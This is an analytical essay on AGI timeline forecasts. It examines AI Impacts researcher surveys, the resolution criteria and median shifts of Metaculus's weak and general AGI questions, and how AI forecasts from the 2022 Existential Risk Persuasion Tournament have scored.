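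Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human level their own area had come since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for full automation of labor. But the 19-year figure is for a typical area, and HLMI requires machines to be better than people at everything, including the tasks that take longest.

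Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation of labor. He proposes pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled forecast makes it harder to quote whichever date one prefers. But giving both dates seems more honest, because 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers and nobody has shown that the truth is more likely to lie between them.

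The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks most respondents had no settled opinion before they were asked. Many of them build vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about when machines will match people at everything. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let gay people serve in the military when the question said "gays" instead of "homosexuals". If he is right, the survey can't show when researchers expect AGI, because many had no expectation before they answered it.

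### Scoring the narrower milestones

Nobody can yet score the predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but AI Impacts also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. Alexander's comparison of the 2016 and 2022 surveys covered 32 tasks, and the 2023 survey covered 39. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded labs "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task can therefore count even if no lab has done it, and a judge may have to guess what a lab could do.

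In 2023 Alexander graded the 32 tasks and found it hard to reach any verdict on the 2016 survey other than "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. Only one fell outside the researchers' range of likely dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

The predictions in the 2022 survey were much less accurate, though the questions were the same. Nine milestones arrived before their median predicted dates, and none arrived after. Some had already been reached when the researchers answered. ChatGPT, released about three months later, met five more, which the median predictions had put four to ten years away. The order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks was also only weakly correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

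Alexander suspects that people habitually predict the same number of years for each kind of problem, such as a few years for something that sounds easy and about 50 for something that sounds very hard. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. Pure habit would have moved the dates six years, while fixed views about when things would happen would have left them unchanged without new evidence. About 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so the shift shows how researchers answer as a group rather than how individuals changed their minds.

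The grading behind these totals is also uncertain, and Alexander calls it "hard and subjective". His table for 2016 marks transcribing speech and showing a video's scene from a new angle as achieved, but his table for 2022 marks both as not achieved. If those two are not counted, four milestones came early instead of six. The 2016 table also seems to show seven late milestones, not six.

Three milestones show how much depends on the judge and on when someone checks:

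- **Poker.** The 2016 median for AI that plays well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2019. In that year a program called Pluribus beat strong players, including a World Series champion, at Texas hold 'em. A strict reader could object that this isn't the same as winning a tournament, but all three of Alexander's judges accepted it. The 2022 respondents put the milestone in 2027, eight years after it had happened by that ruling.
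- **Angry Birds.** The median was 2020 in the 2016 survey and 2024 in the 2022 survey. In 2022 researchers expected this task to fall before any other. It was still unconquered when Alexander wrote.
- **New mathematical theorems.** The 2016 median for theorems as difficult as those in top journals was 2066, and the 2022 median was 2037. In 2023 researchers put it 22 years away, according to VentureBeat, and put solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems 27 years away.

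*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) began as a survey of graduate students at MIT. It records the announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI's release that October of more than 700 solutions to other open problems. A cautious judge would wait for mathematicians to check the Navier–Stokes proof before accepting it. But if even a handful of the 700 results are correct and good enough for a top journal, the milestone about theorems arrived about 40 years before the 2016 median and 11 years before the 2022 median.

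Of the 32 milestones, 11 had a 2016 median date of 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached five of those when Alexander wrote. A well-calibrated group could expect about that many, so the researchers seem to have been roughly right about the near future. But in 2023 nobody could yet show that their dates for the distant milestones were too early, and only a very early success could have shown that they were too late. Four milestones had 2016 medians after 2026: decoding an unknown language, writing a bestselling novel, matching the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving new theorems. By 2022 the medians for the last three had moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

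The short-range forecasts of 2016 can fairly be called "about right", but that description is a poor guide to the long-range ones, which are more like a forecast of AGI. Researchers have also expected some abilities too early. The 2016 respondents expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and machines still couldn't do so in 2023. Someone whose definition of AGI includes physical work could take the laundry forecast as the better precedent.

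### What the public expects

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* survey asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, which is a narrower event than AGI. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

The institute also asked for the longest such task that AI would complete, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The groups gave similar answers, with the public saying 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. AI could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, so the public's answer implies a doubling in about eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, ten years before the public's median date. Some members of the public may expect progress to slow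 sharply. But people may also not have connected the two answers, since the mismatch resembles the one among AI researchers, who gave different dates when AI Impacts asked the question the other way around.

Other results suggest that the public expects slower change. Portfolio reports that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The public is also less optimistic about AI's effects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Neither finding gives a date for AGI, because someone can expect AI to spread slowly through workplaces and still expect an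 early laboratory breakthrough, or the reverse.

### What a moving median can show

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the predicted wait until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in the predicted date. Most of that 19-year change came between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared.

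The change between 2022 and 2023 seems to reflect a real shift in opinion. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who had answered the same version of the question and found a difference that would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0001). The addition of four venues doesn't seem to explain the change, since researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

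The forecasts for narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. But about half of these tasks had been forecast to be only five years away in 2022. With the date one year earlier and a year already gone, a five-year wait fell to three, which is about the same proportional drop as for HLMI. The larger change in years therefore does not show that the HLMI forecast reflected a mood rather than a judgment about technology.

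A shift in opinion doesn't show whether the new date is more accurate than the old one, because the median would move whether researchers had learned something from ChatGPT or overreacted to it. The shift also doesn't prove that the 2022 respondents were careless, since good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes.

The direction of the changes is a little more informative. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because they should already have made any change they could predict. The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three repeat surveys, which might mean that researchers are reacting too slowly. However, if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four, and the first move was only a year. The date for full automation of labor moved 28 years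 later between 2016 and 2022 before it started moving earlier.

Comparing different surveys is even riskier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median date was therefore no later than 2031, more than a decade before AI Impacts' 2042. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than doing *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The sample was also small, so the poll is weak evidence that researchers have changed their expected dates for HLMI since December 2024.

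The survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. Two thirds of respondents thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, yet 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% said both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but anyone who said that AGI already exists and that reaching it would take a breakthrough was probably using two definitions of AGI.

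## Metaculus's two questions on when AGI will arrive

Most of the dates that people quote as "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" come from two questions that opened on the site in 2020. Metaculus lets anyone forecast and revise as often as they like, and awards points once a question resolves. AI Impacts, by contrast, asks researchers for a date every year or so and does not score their answers. Both Metaculus questions have written criteria, which should make the forecasts easier to check than survey answers.

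### How Metaculus turns forecasts into a date

On a date question, forecasters use sliders to draw a probability curve over the period the question allows, and any remaining probability goes to later dates. Metaculus averages the forecasters' latest curves into a "community prediction", giving more weight to recent ones. The date people quote is the median of this average curve.

Recent forecasts count for more, so a fairly small number of active forecasters can move the median, and someone who entered a forecast in 2021 and never updated it has little influence. Both questions are scheduled to stay open until about 2200 if no system qualifies, so a person who thinks AGI is a century away can't expect to see a final score.

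### What the two questions require

Metaculus' older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It had 1,674 forecasters by August 2025. The more demanding question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had 1,741. The weak question's conditions are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The general question's conditions only have to be achievable by "at least some humans", according to the copy of its criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

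| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
| Exam or code | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt |
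| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

Both questions require one unified system to do every task, because Metaculus wanted to exclude a bundle of specialized programs with a common label. For the weak question, the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while it plays the game.

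The weak question can resolve in two ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, or its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system would meet them. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, so he needs only one of them to agree with him. The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities were first described in public, so a ruling can come long after the date it establishes.

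### The Turing test from a discontinued contest

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay from 2023, reconstructs the rules from archived web pages. The finals had four judges, four chatbots and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one chatbot and one person for 25 minutes, and a chatbot won silver if it fooled half the judges. The organizers last held the contest in 2019, in a different format without judges, and then discontinued it. The Metaculus question opened in January 2020, so this condition has always referred to a discontinued contest.

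The question requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, so someone other than the prize's organizers could run it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the prize itself. It opened in September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" about a month later.

Even with the format settled, the meaning of "reliably" is unclear, because the criteria don't specify how many contests a system has to win. A machine that no judge could tell from a person would fool each judge half the time. If the judges decide independently, it would fool at least two of the four, and so win silver, in only about 69% of contests. A machine that fooled each judge just 30% of the time would still win silver in about 35% of contests.

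A machine can score higher than a perfect imitation would if judges find it more human than the humans. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats, and at that rate it would win silver in 94% of contests. The main dispute is whether it would keep up that rate for 25 minutes against experts. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that adversarial questioning makes this the hardest of the four conditions, because a judge who finds one weak point can keep pressing on it. It also reports from experience that even an unpracticed judge could usually spot a chatbot within two minutes. The GPT-4.5 result has made that observation out of date, but the argument still applies to expert judges. Metaculus's staff also read the condition strictly, as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

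A very capable system also has to hide some of its ability. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, noted that a machine that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. Refusals are another giveaway. A judge could ask for instructions to make a chemical weapon and see whether the reply sounds like a company's safety policy. A developer could train both habits away, but most customers have no use for a system that pretends to be a person.

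Forecasters were unsure about this condition too, putting the chance at 60% on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* People also still disagree about whether language models have passed a Turing test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes those who think the models have passed and are therefore intelligent, those who think the models have passed but aren't intelligent, and those who think the models haven't passed.

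### The schemas and the exam

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using ordinary knowledge of the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must be the trophy. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, shared the claim that GPT-3 had met the Winograd condition, GPT-4 the SAT condition and GPT-4.5 the Turing test condition, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports the claim and describes it as a discussion point rather than a validated result. The article is itself unreliable, since it suggests that the remaining game might be Breakout or Space Invaders.

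The credit to GPT-3 is probably too generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, its much stronger successor, scored 87.5% on Winogrande, which is short of 90%. Today's best systems would probably reach 90%, given how far systems have advanced since 2023. Anyone with access to a model can run the test, so this condition is easy to check.

The SAT condition is hard to judge because the original wording also required the system to have "less than ten SAT exams as part of the training data". Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, which probably include far more than ten exams. They rarely publish a list of the contents, so an outsider couldn't have checked whether a model met the limit. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 was already well above the 75th percentile in mathematics in 2023, but the limit, taken literally, might have disqualified it and every other leading model.

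Forecasters were still quoting the limit in 2024, but a later copy of the question doesn't include it. The summary in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* also omits it, though perhaps for brevity. If Metaculus removed the limit, the condition went from nearly impossible to verify to almost certainly met. That makes the question easier to resolve, but it is unfair to forecasters who gave a late date because of the limit.

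Metaculus has a separate question about the exam, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*. Forecasters gave this a 70% chance of happening by 2025. At the end of December 2024, the question was closed but still unresolved.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the unified system

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The game became a standard problem in AI research because it rarely awards points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. The weak question requires a system to learn the game using only the screen and the standard controls, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

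Specialized programs have played Atari games well for years, but the system that meets this condition must also hold the conversation and sit the exam. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when researchers had GPT-3 for language and the program Agent57 for Atari games. But those were two separate systems, which the unity clause excludes. The article also tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colors.

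That evidence is old by the standards of the field, and a newer agent might well finish the game. But suppose a language model writes a small game-playing program, trains it for 90 hours and then describes what the program is doing. A judge would still have to decide whether to be lenient and call this one system using a tool, or be strict and call it two systems. A language model was probably also trained on descriptions of all 24 rooms, and the criteria don't specify whether that counts toward learning the game.

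A company could try to avoid these difficulties by stating that its system meets the conditions, just as some markets pay out on a company's announcement. But to be credible, the statement would have to cover an Atari game from 1984 and a Turing test in a discontinued format, and few customers or investors care about either.

One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

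### Where the forecasts have gone

Both questions were still open on July 26, 2026, when Metaculus listed a median for each, though it may have ruled on one or both later that year. A qualifying system could already exist while a question is open, because Metaculus can backdate a ruling.

The table shows how the forecasts have moved. The figures for March 2026 come from a saved list on Longterm Wiki.

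| Date of forecast | Weak question: 25% chance by | Weak question: median | Weak question: 75% chance by | General question: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | | October 2028 | | |
| December 2024 | September 2025 | October 2026 | May 2029 | |
| August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 | July 2032 |
| March 2026 | | April 2028 | | August 2032 |
| July 2026 | | August 2028 | | October 2032 |

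In July 2026 the weak question's median was almost the same date as it had been four years before, so the time left until that date had shrunk from more than six years to about two. In between, forecasters moved the median about three years earlier and then moved it back. It was October 18, 2025 when someone opened the Manifold market on weak AGI by 2025.

Small changes in the medians mean little. The general question's median, for example, was April 2033 in late February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and August 2032 about three weeks later. But the weak question's move from October 2026 to August 2028 is too large to dismiss as noise.

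#### Time passing without a result

Some of the median forecast's move to a later date should have happened even if nobody learned anything new about AI. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the weak question's date would fall before September 2025. Once September arrived with no qualifying system, only the other 75% should have remained. Its median was the date by which the December forecast reached a cumulative 62.5%, around the end of 2027. The actual median in August 2025 was April 2027, so forecasters had moved it later by less than the passage of time alone required.

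The same happened over the next eleven months. Roughly 36% of the probability in the August 2025 forecast was on dates that had passed by July 2026, a figure interpolated from the published points on the curve. Removing that 36% would put the July 2026 median in about spring 2029, but the actual median was August 2028.

These calculations assume that a date can no longer be the answer once it passes without a ruling. That isn't quite true, because rulings can be backdated, and some people leave old forecasts in place. Correcting for both would make the expected delays smaller, but the later dates can still be explained without any bad news about AI.

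#### Slower expected progress

Some forecasters did come to expect slower progress during this period. Kokotajlo, for instance, moved his median from 2028 to 2030. But if the whole Metaculus crowd had shared this view, the general question's median should have moved much later. By the same method as above, the passage of time alone would have moved it from July 2032 to about the start of 2034, but it moved only to October 2032.

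Events don't support the slowdown either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's results cover AI progress rather than the expectations of people on Metaculus, but a forecaster who noticed that progress would have had reason to move dates earlier. The blogger thezvi describes some doing so by November 2026 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

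#### Closer reading of the criteria

Another possibility is that people first forecast "weak AGI" as they imagined it and read the question's conditions only later. This would explain why the weak question's median moved so much while the general question's hardly moved. In 2022, a reader could ignore the conditions about an old game and a defunct prize because everything still seemed years away, but such details matter more when capable systems already exist.

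The medians can't separate this from the effect of time passing. Other questions do show how sensitive forecasters are to wording, or how inattentive they are. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, which implies a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. A month earlier, forecasters had given an 85% chance that a computer would pass the two-hour test in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet by the same deadline. The tests may differ in difficulty, and only 175 people had answered the first question, but a gap of about 30 percentage points is large for two long Turing tests.

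The general question includes a test similar to the one forecast for May 2029, but its median was about three years later. If the two groups of forecasters are consistent with each other, they must expect another of the general question's conditions to take longer. This is most likely assembling the model car, since systems were already close to the 90% mark on MMLU in 2023.

#### Doubt that anyone will run the tests

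People might also give late dates because they expect AI to be capable of meeting the conditions long before anyone checks. If many thought that nobody would ever check, they should put a lot of probability after 2200, when the question closes. That share was only 1.8% in December 2024 and 2.3% in August 2025, so most seem to expect a ruling eventually. They may still expect the tests to take a few extra years, which would push the median later without showing up in that share, and could explain some of the difference.

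The record so far is barely useful for judging the forecasters' accuracy. In 2023 they gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by July 2024. In December 2024 they gave 25% to arrival by September 2025, and in August 2025 they gave 25% to arrival by January 2026. The question was still open after each date. If the forecasts had covered separate periods and 25% had been the right probability for each, all three dates would still pass without a result about 42% of the time.

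### Criteria that a stranger can apply

Many people complain that neither question is about AGI. The tasks are short, and someone could train a system to do them without making it useful for a week of ordinary office work. The general question could also resolve too late, because it would stay open if AI took over all the work people do at computers but no robot could assemble the model car.

Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance that the market's creator would look at the system that resolves the general question and not feel comfortable calling it AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the number is weak evidence. But the market illustrates the problem with using personal judgment instead of fixed criteria, because its outcome depends on how one person feels. The market on weak AGI by 2025 relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one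 potential bettor refused to take part because they considered such experts biased. With fixed criteria, two people can agree on what would count even if they don't trust each other's judgment or have the same idea of intelligence.

The weak question's writer made this choice knowingly, conceding in the original text that AGI is hard to define and asking for a definition tied to "established benchmarks". People who quote the median as a forecast of AGI leave out that qualification. As thezvi writes of timelines in general, "Different people are talking about different things." Readers could still use the median as a forecast of the question's four conditions, provided that the forecasters were also predicting those conditions and not AGI in some other sense.

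The stronger objection is that the weak question's criteria are less precise than they look. A stranger could check a Winogrande score or count 24 rooms in a game, but those results reveal little about general intelligence. The Turing test condition comes closest to what people mean by AGI, but it is also the vaguest, because the stranger would have to decide what "reliably" means, who counts as an expert judge and whether a new contest resembles an old one.

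Precise wording causes problems when forecasters care more about the letter of a question than its subject. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026, says that prediction markets and Metaculus keep frustrating people who want useful forecasts "by gaming resolution criteria". The rules allow a forecaster to bet against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge, but that bet mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about whether anyone will bother to test an AI on the game.

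Metaculus could have avoided some of these problems by naming an organizer for the Turing test, setting the number of contests, and saying in advance what would replace a test that people stopped running. Making those changes now is harder because each would alter what more than 1,600 people had been forecasting, and the SAT limit shows how much can depend on one clause. If Metaculus leaves the wording alone, the forecasts stay comparable from year to year, but they depend more and more on a discontinued contest and an Atari game.

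## The 2022 forecasting tournament and how its AI forecasts scored

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had one group of 169 people work on a shared set of questions from June to October 2022. On Metaculus, by contrast, anyone can join a question at any time, so the group behind the median keeps changing. The tournament's participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as well as how well AI would do on certain tests over the next few years and when AGI would arrive. Many of the short-range answers are now known, so we can score those forecasts and ask what we can infer from the scores about the AGI dates.

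### Who took part and how it worked

About half the participants were *superforecasters*, a name that comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helps run the institute, had earlier led the project. Each year it gave the name to its most accurate 2% of forecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. These forecasters had earned the name on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be.

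The other participants were experts who had published on or worked on at least one of the threats. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AGI forecasts, swaps the two numbers, apparently by mistake.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a grave danger. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The AI experts who stayed may have expected faster progress than AI researchers in general.

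The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, and wrote more than five million words in total.

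The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for such long-range questions, because feedback comes slowly and good short-range substitutes are hard to find. The organizers therefore also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' answers.

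In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good estimates. Few people changed their minds. Some participants later blamed the format, describing hurried notes, anonymous teammates and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. But better conditions may not have helped much. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about a later project on AI risk. The project's 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought they largely understood one another's arguments, but their views barely moved closer together.

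### Four AI results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, using figures from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

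| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Low probabilities don't necessarily show bad forecasting, because nobody can know in advance exactly how well a system will do. But suppose each figure is the chance that people gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If a group is well calibrated, that figure should be below 50% half the time and below 20% one time in five. The superforecasters' four figures were all about 20% or lower. If the results were unrelated, a well-calibrated group would get figures that low only about once in 600 tries. The experts'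 figures were all below 44%, which would happen about once in 28 tries.

All four results also favor the experts over the superforecasters. If the results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 (using unrounded ratios)

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then put more than 98% on the experts.

That is much too strong, because the results weren't independent. The same advances in training language models raised scores on all four tests, and anyone who expected those advances would have given all four results a higher probability. In the extreme case, AI could reach olympiad gold by July 2025 only if it also did this well on the other three tests. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio would fall from 65 to 3.7, and trust in the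 experts should rise only from 50% to 79%. The right ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, and closer to 3.7 because the four tests have so much in common.

The olympiad result was also close. Google DeepMind's 35 points out of 42 were exactly enough for a gold medal that year. If the best systems had scored one point fewer, the superforecasters would have done better on this question, although only by about 98 to 91. The experts' 8.6% was close to the figure Paul Christiano gave in his comparison with Eliezer Yudkowsky, so it was hardly a bold forecast.

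### Equal accuracy overall

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts must therefore have done worse than the superforecasters on other subjects. Overall, even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

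The forecasters seem to have overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

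In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the experts did better on the four AI results more because of optimism than knowledge. Two fields are too few to tell. But if optimism is the explanation, the experts' success on tests up to 2025 is a poor reason to trust their dates for AGI, because an optimist would give an early date whether progress was about to continue or stall.

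Participants forecast better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, which may be because taking part helped or because better forecasters chose to take part. The comparison group scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to suggest an edge over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

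This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The simple rules would be much harder to apply to AGI. Predicting "no change" would mean predicting that AGI never arrives, and to extend a trend, a forecaster would first have to choose something to measure and decide what value of it counts as AGI.

Participants disagreed widely about long-term dangers. AI experts, for example, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

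Accurate forecasters were spread across the range of opinion, so picking out the most accurate wouldn't settle the argument about risk. Short-range accuracy may still be useful for judging long-range forecasts, but 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. The correlations also don't directly concern AGI dates, since a person can expect AGI in 2035 and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2080 and think it will be a disaster.

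### Nick Bostrom as the judge of AGI

The organizers chose Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his book *Superintelligence*, as the judge of whether AGI exists. They asked forecasters for the probability that he will affirm that it exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives the median answers.

| | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
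| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The medians don't show how much some opinions differed. The teams' notes included one argument for forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, and another for forecasts close to zero by 2030 and between 15% and 40% by 2050.

Naming Nick Bostrom as the only judge avoids some of the problems with the Metaculus questions. Nobody has to revive a discontinued chatbot contest or test a system on an old video game, and there are no other judges to disagree with him. But the forecast is then partly about what Bostrom will think. Two people could agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether he will call it AGI. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles. Another used Bostrom's argument that we might be living in a simulation, and suggested that whoever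 runs it might block full AI. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the forecasts for that year can hardly depend only on his judgment.

We will learn much more from the 2030 answer if it is yes. A yes would favor the AI experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should then put 90% on the experts. A no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would raise trust in them from 50% to 52%. Even a yes should be interpreted cautiously, because the experts' 9% forecast is the median of just five people. The larger group of experts gave 3%, so a yes would favor them over the superforecasters by only 3 to 1.

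A no in 2030 would also leave the two groups' disagreement about 2050 almost unchanged, though the superforecasters would have been slightly more accurate about 2030. Removing the probability that each group gave to a yes by 2030 leaves an implied chance of a yes by 2050 of about 20% for the superforecasters and about 41% for the AI experts.

#### A second AGI question, with tests

The organizers also asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions. These conditions are close to those of Metaculus's general question, except that the system must learn Montezuma's Revenge instead of assembling the model car.

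The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and they gave only a 5% chance of a date before 2035. The median was 2046 both for all experts and for AI experts, who gave a 5% chance of a date before 2029. Metaculus's median for its general question was 2040 when the tournament ended. One team noticed that the tournament's version looked easier and so should come sooner, but concluded that Metaculus forecasters were underestimating how hard it is for one system to do several different tasks. The Metaculus median has since moved to 2032, while the superforecasters gave the easier version less than a 5% chance of arriving by then. No system has yet shown which group is right.

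As with the Metaculus questions, some of the delay may reflect doubts about whether anyone would run the test. One team doubted that anyone would make it a priority to prove a system can win at Montezuma's Revenge, and another warned that the question might never resolve if researchers chose a different game.

A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world just as deeply. The superforecasters' median was a 13% chance by 2070. Among those who had also answered the Bostrom question, however, the median chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was 21%. Experts gave 25% by 2070 in the survey and 45.5% by 2050 on the Bostrom question.

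The superforecasters' three AGI forecasts are quite different, so anyone who quotes one has to choose among them, but they needn't contradict each other. Far more people answered the survey than the Bostrom question, survey respondents weren't paid for accuracy, and Bostrom might recognize AGI long before machines can replace every worker. But AI researchers gave similarly mismatched dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, and people in both groups may not have compared their own answers.

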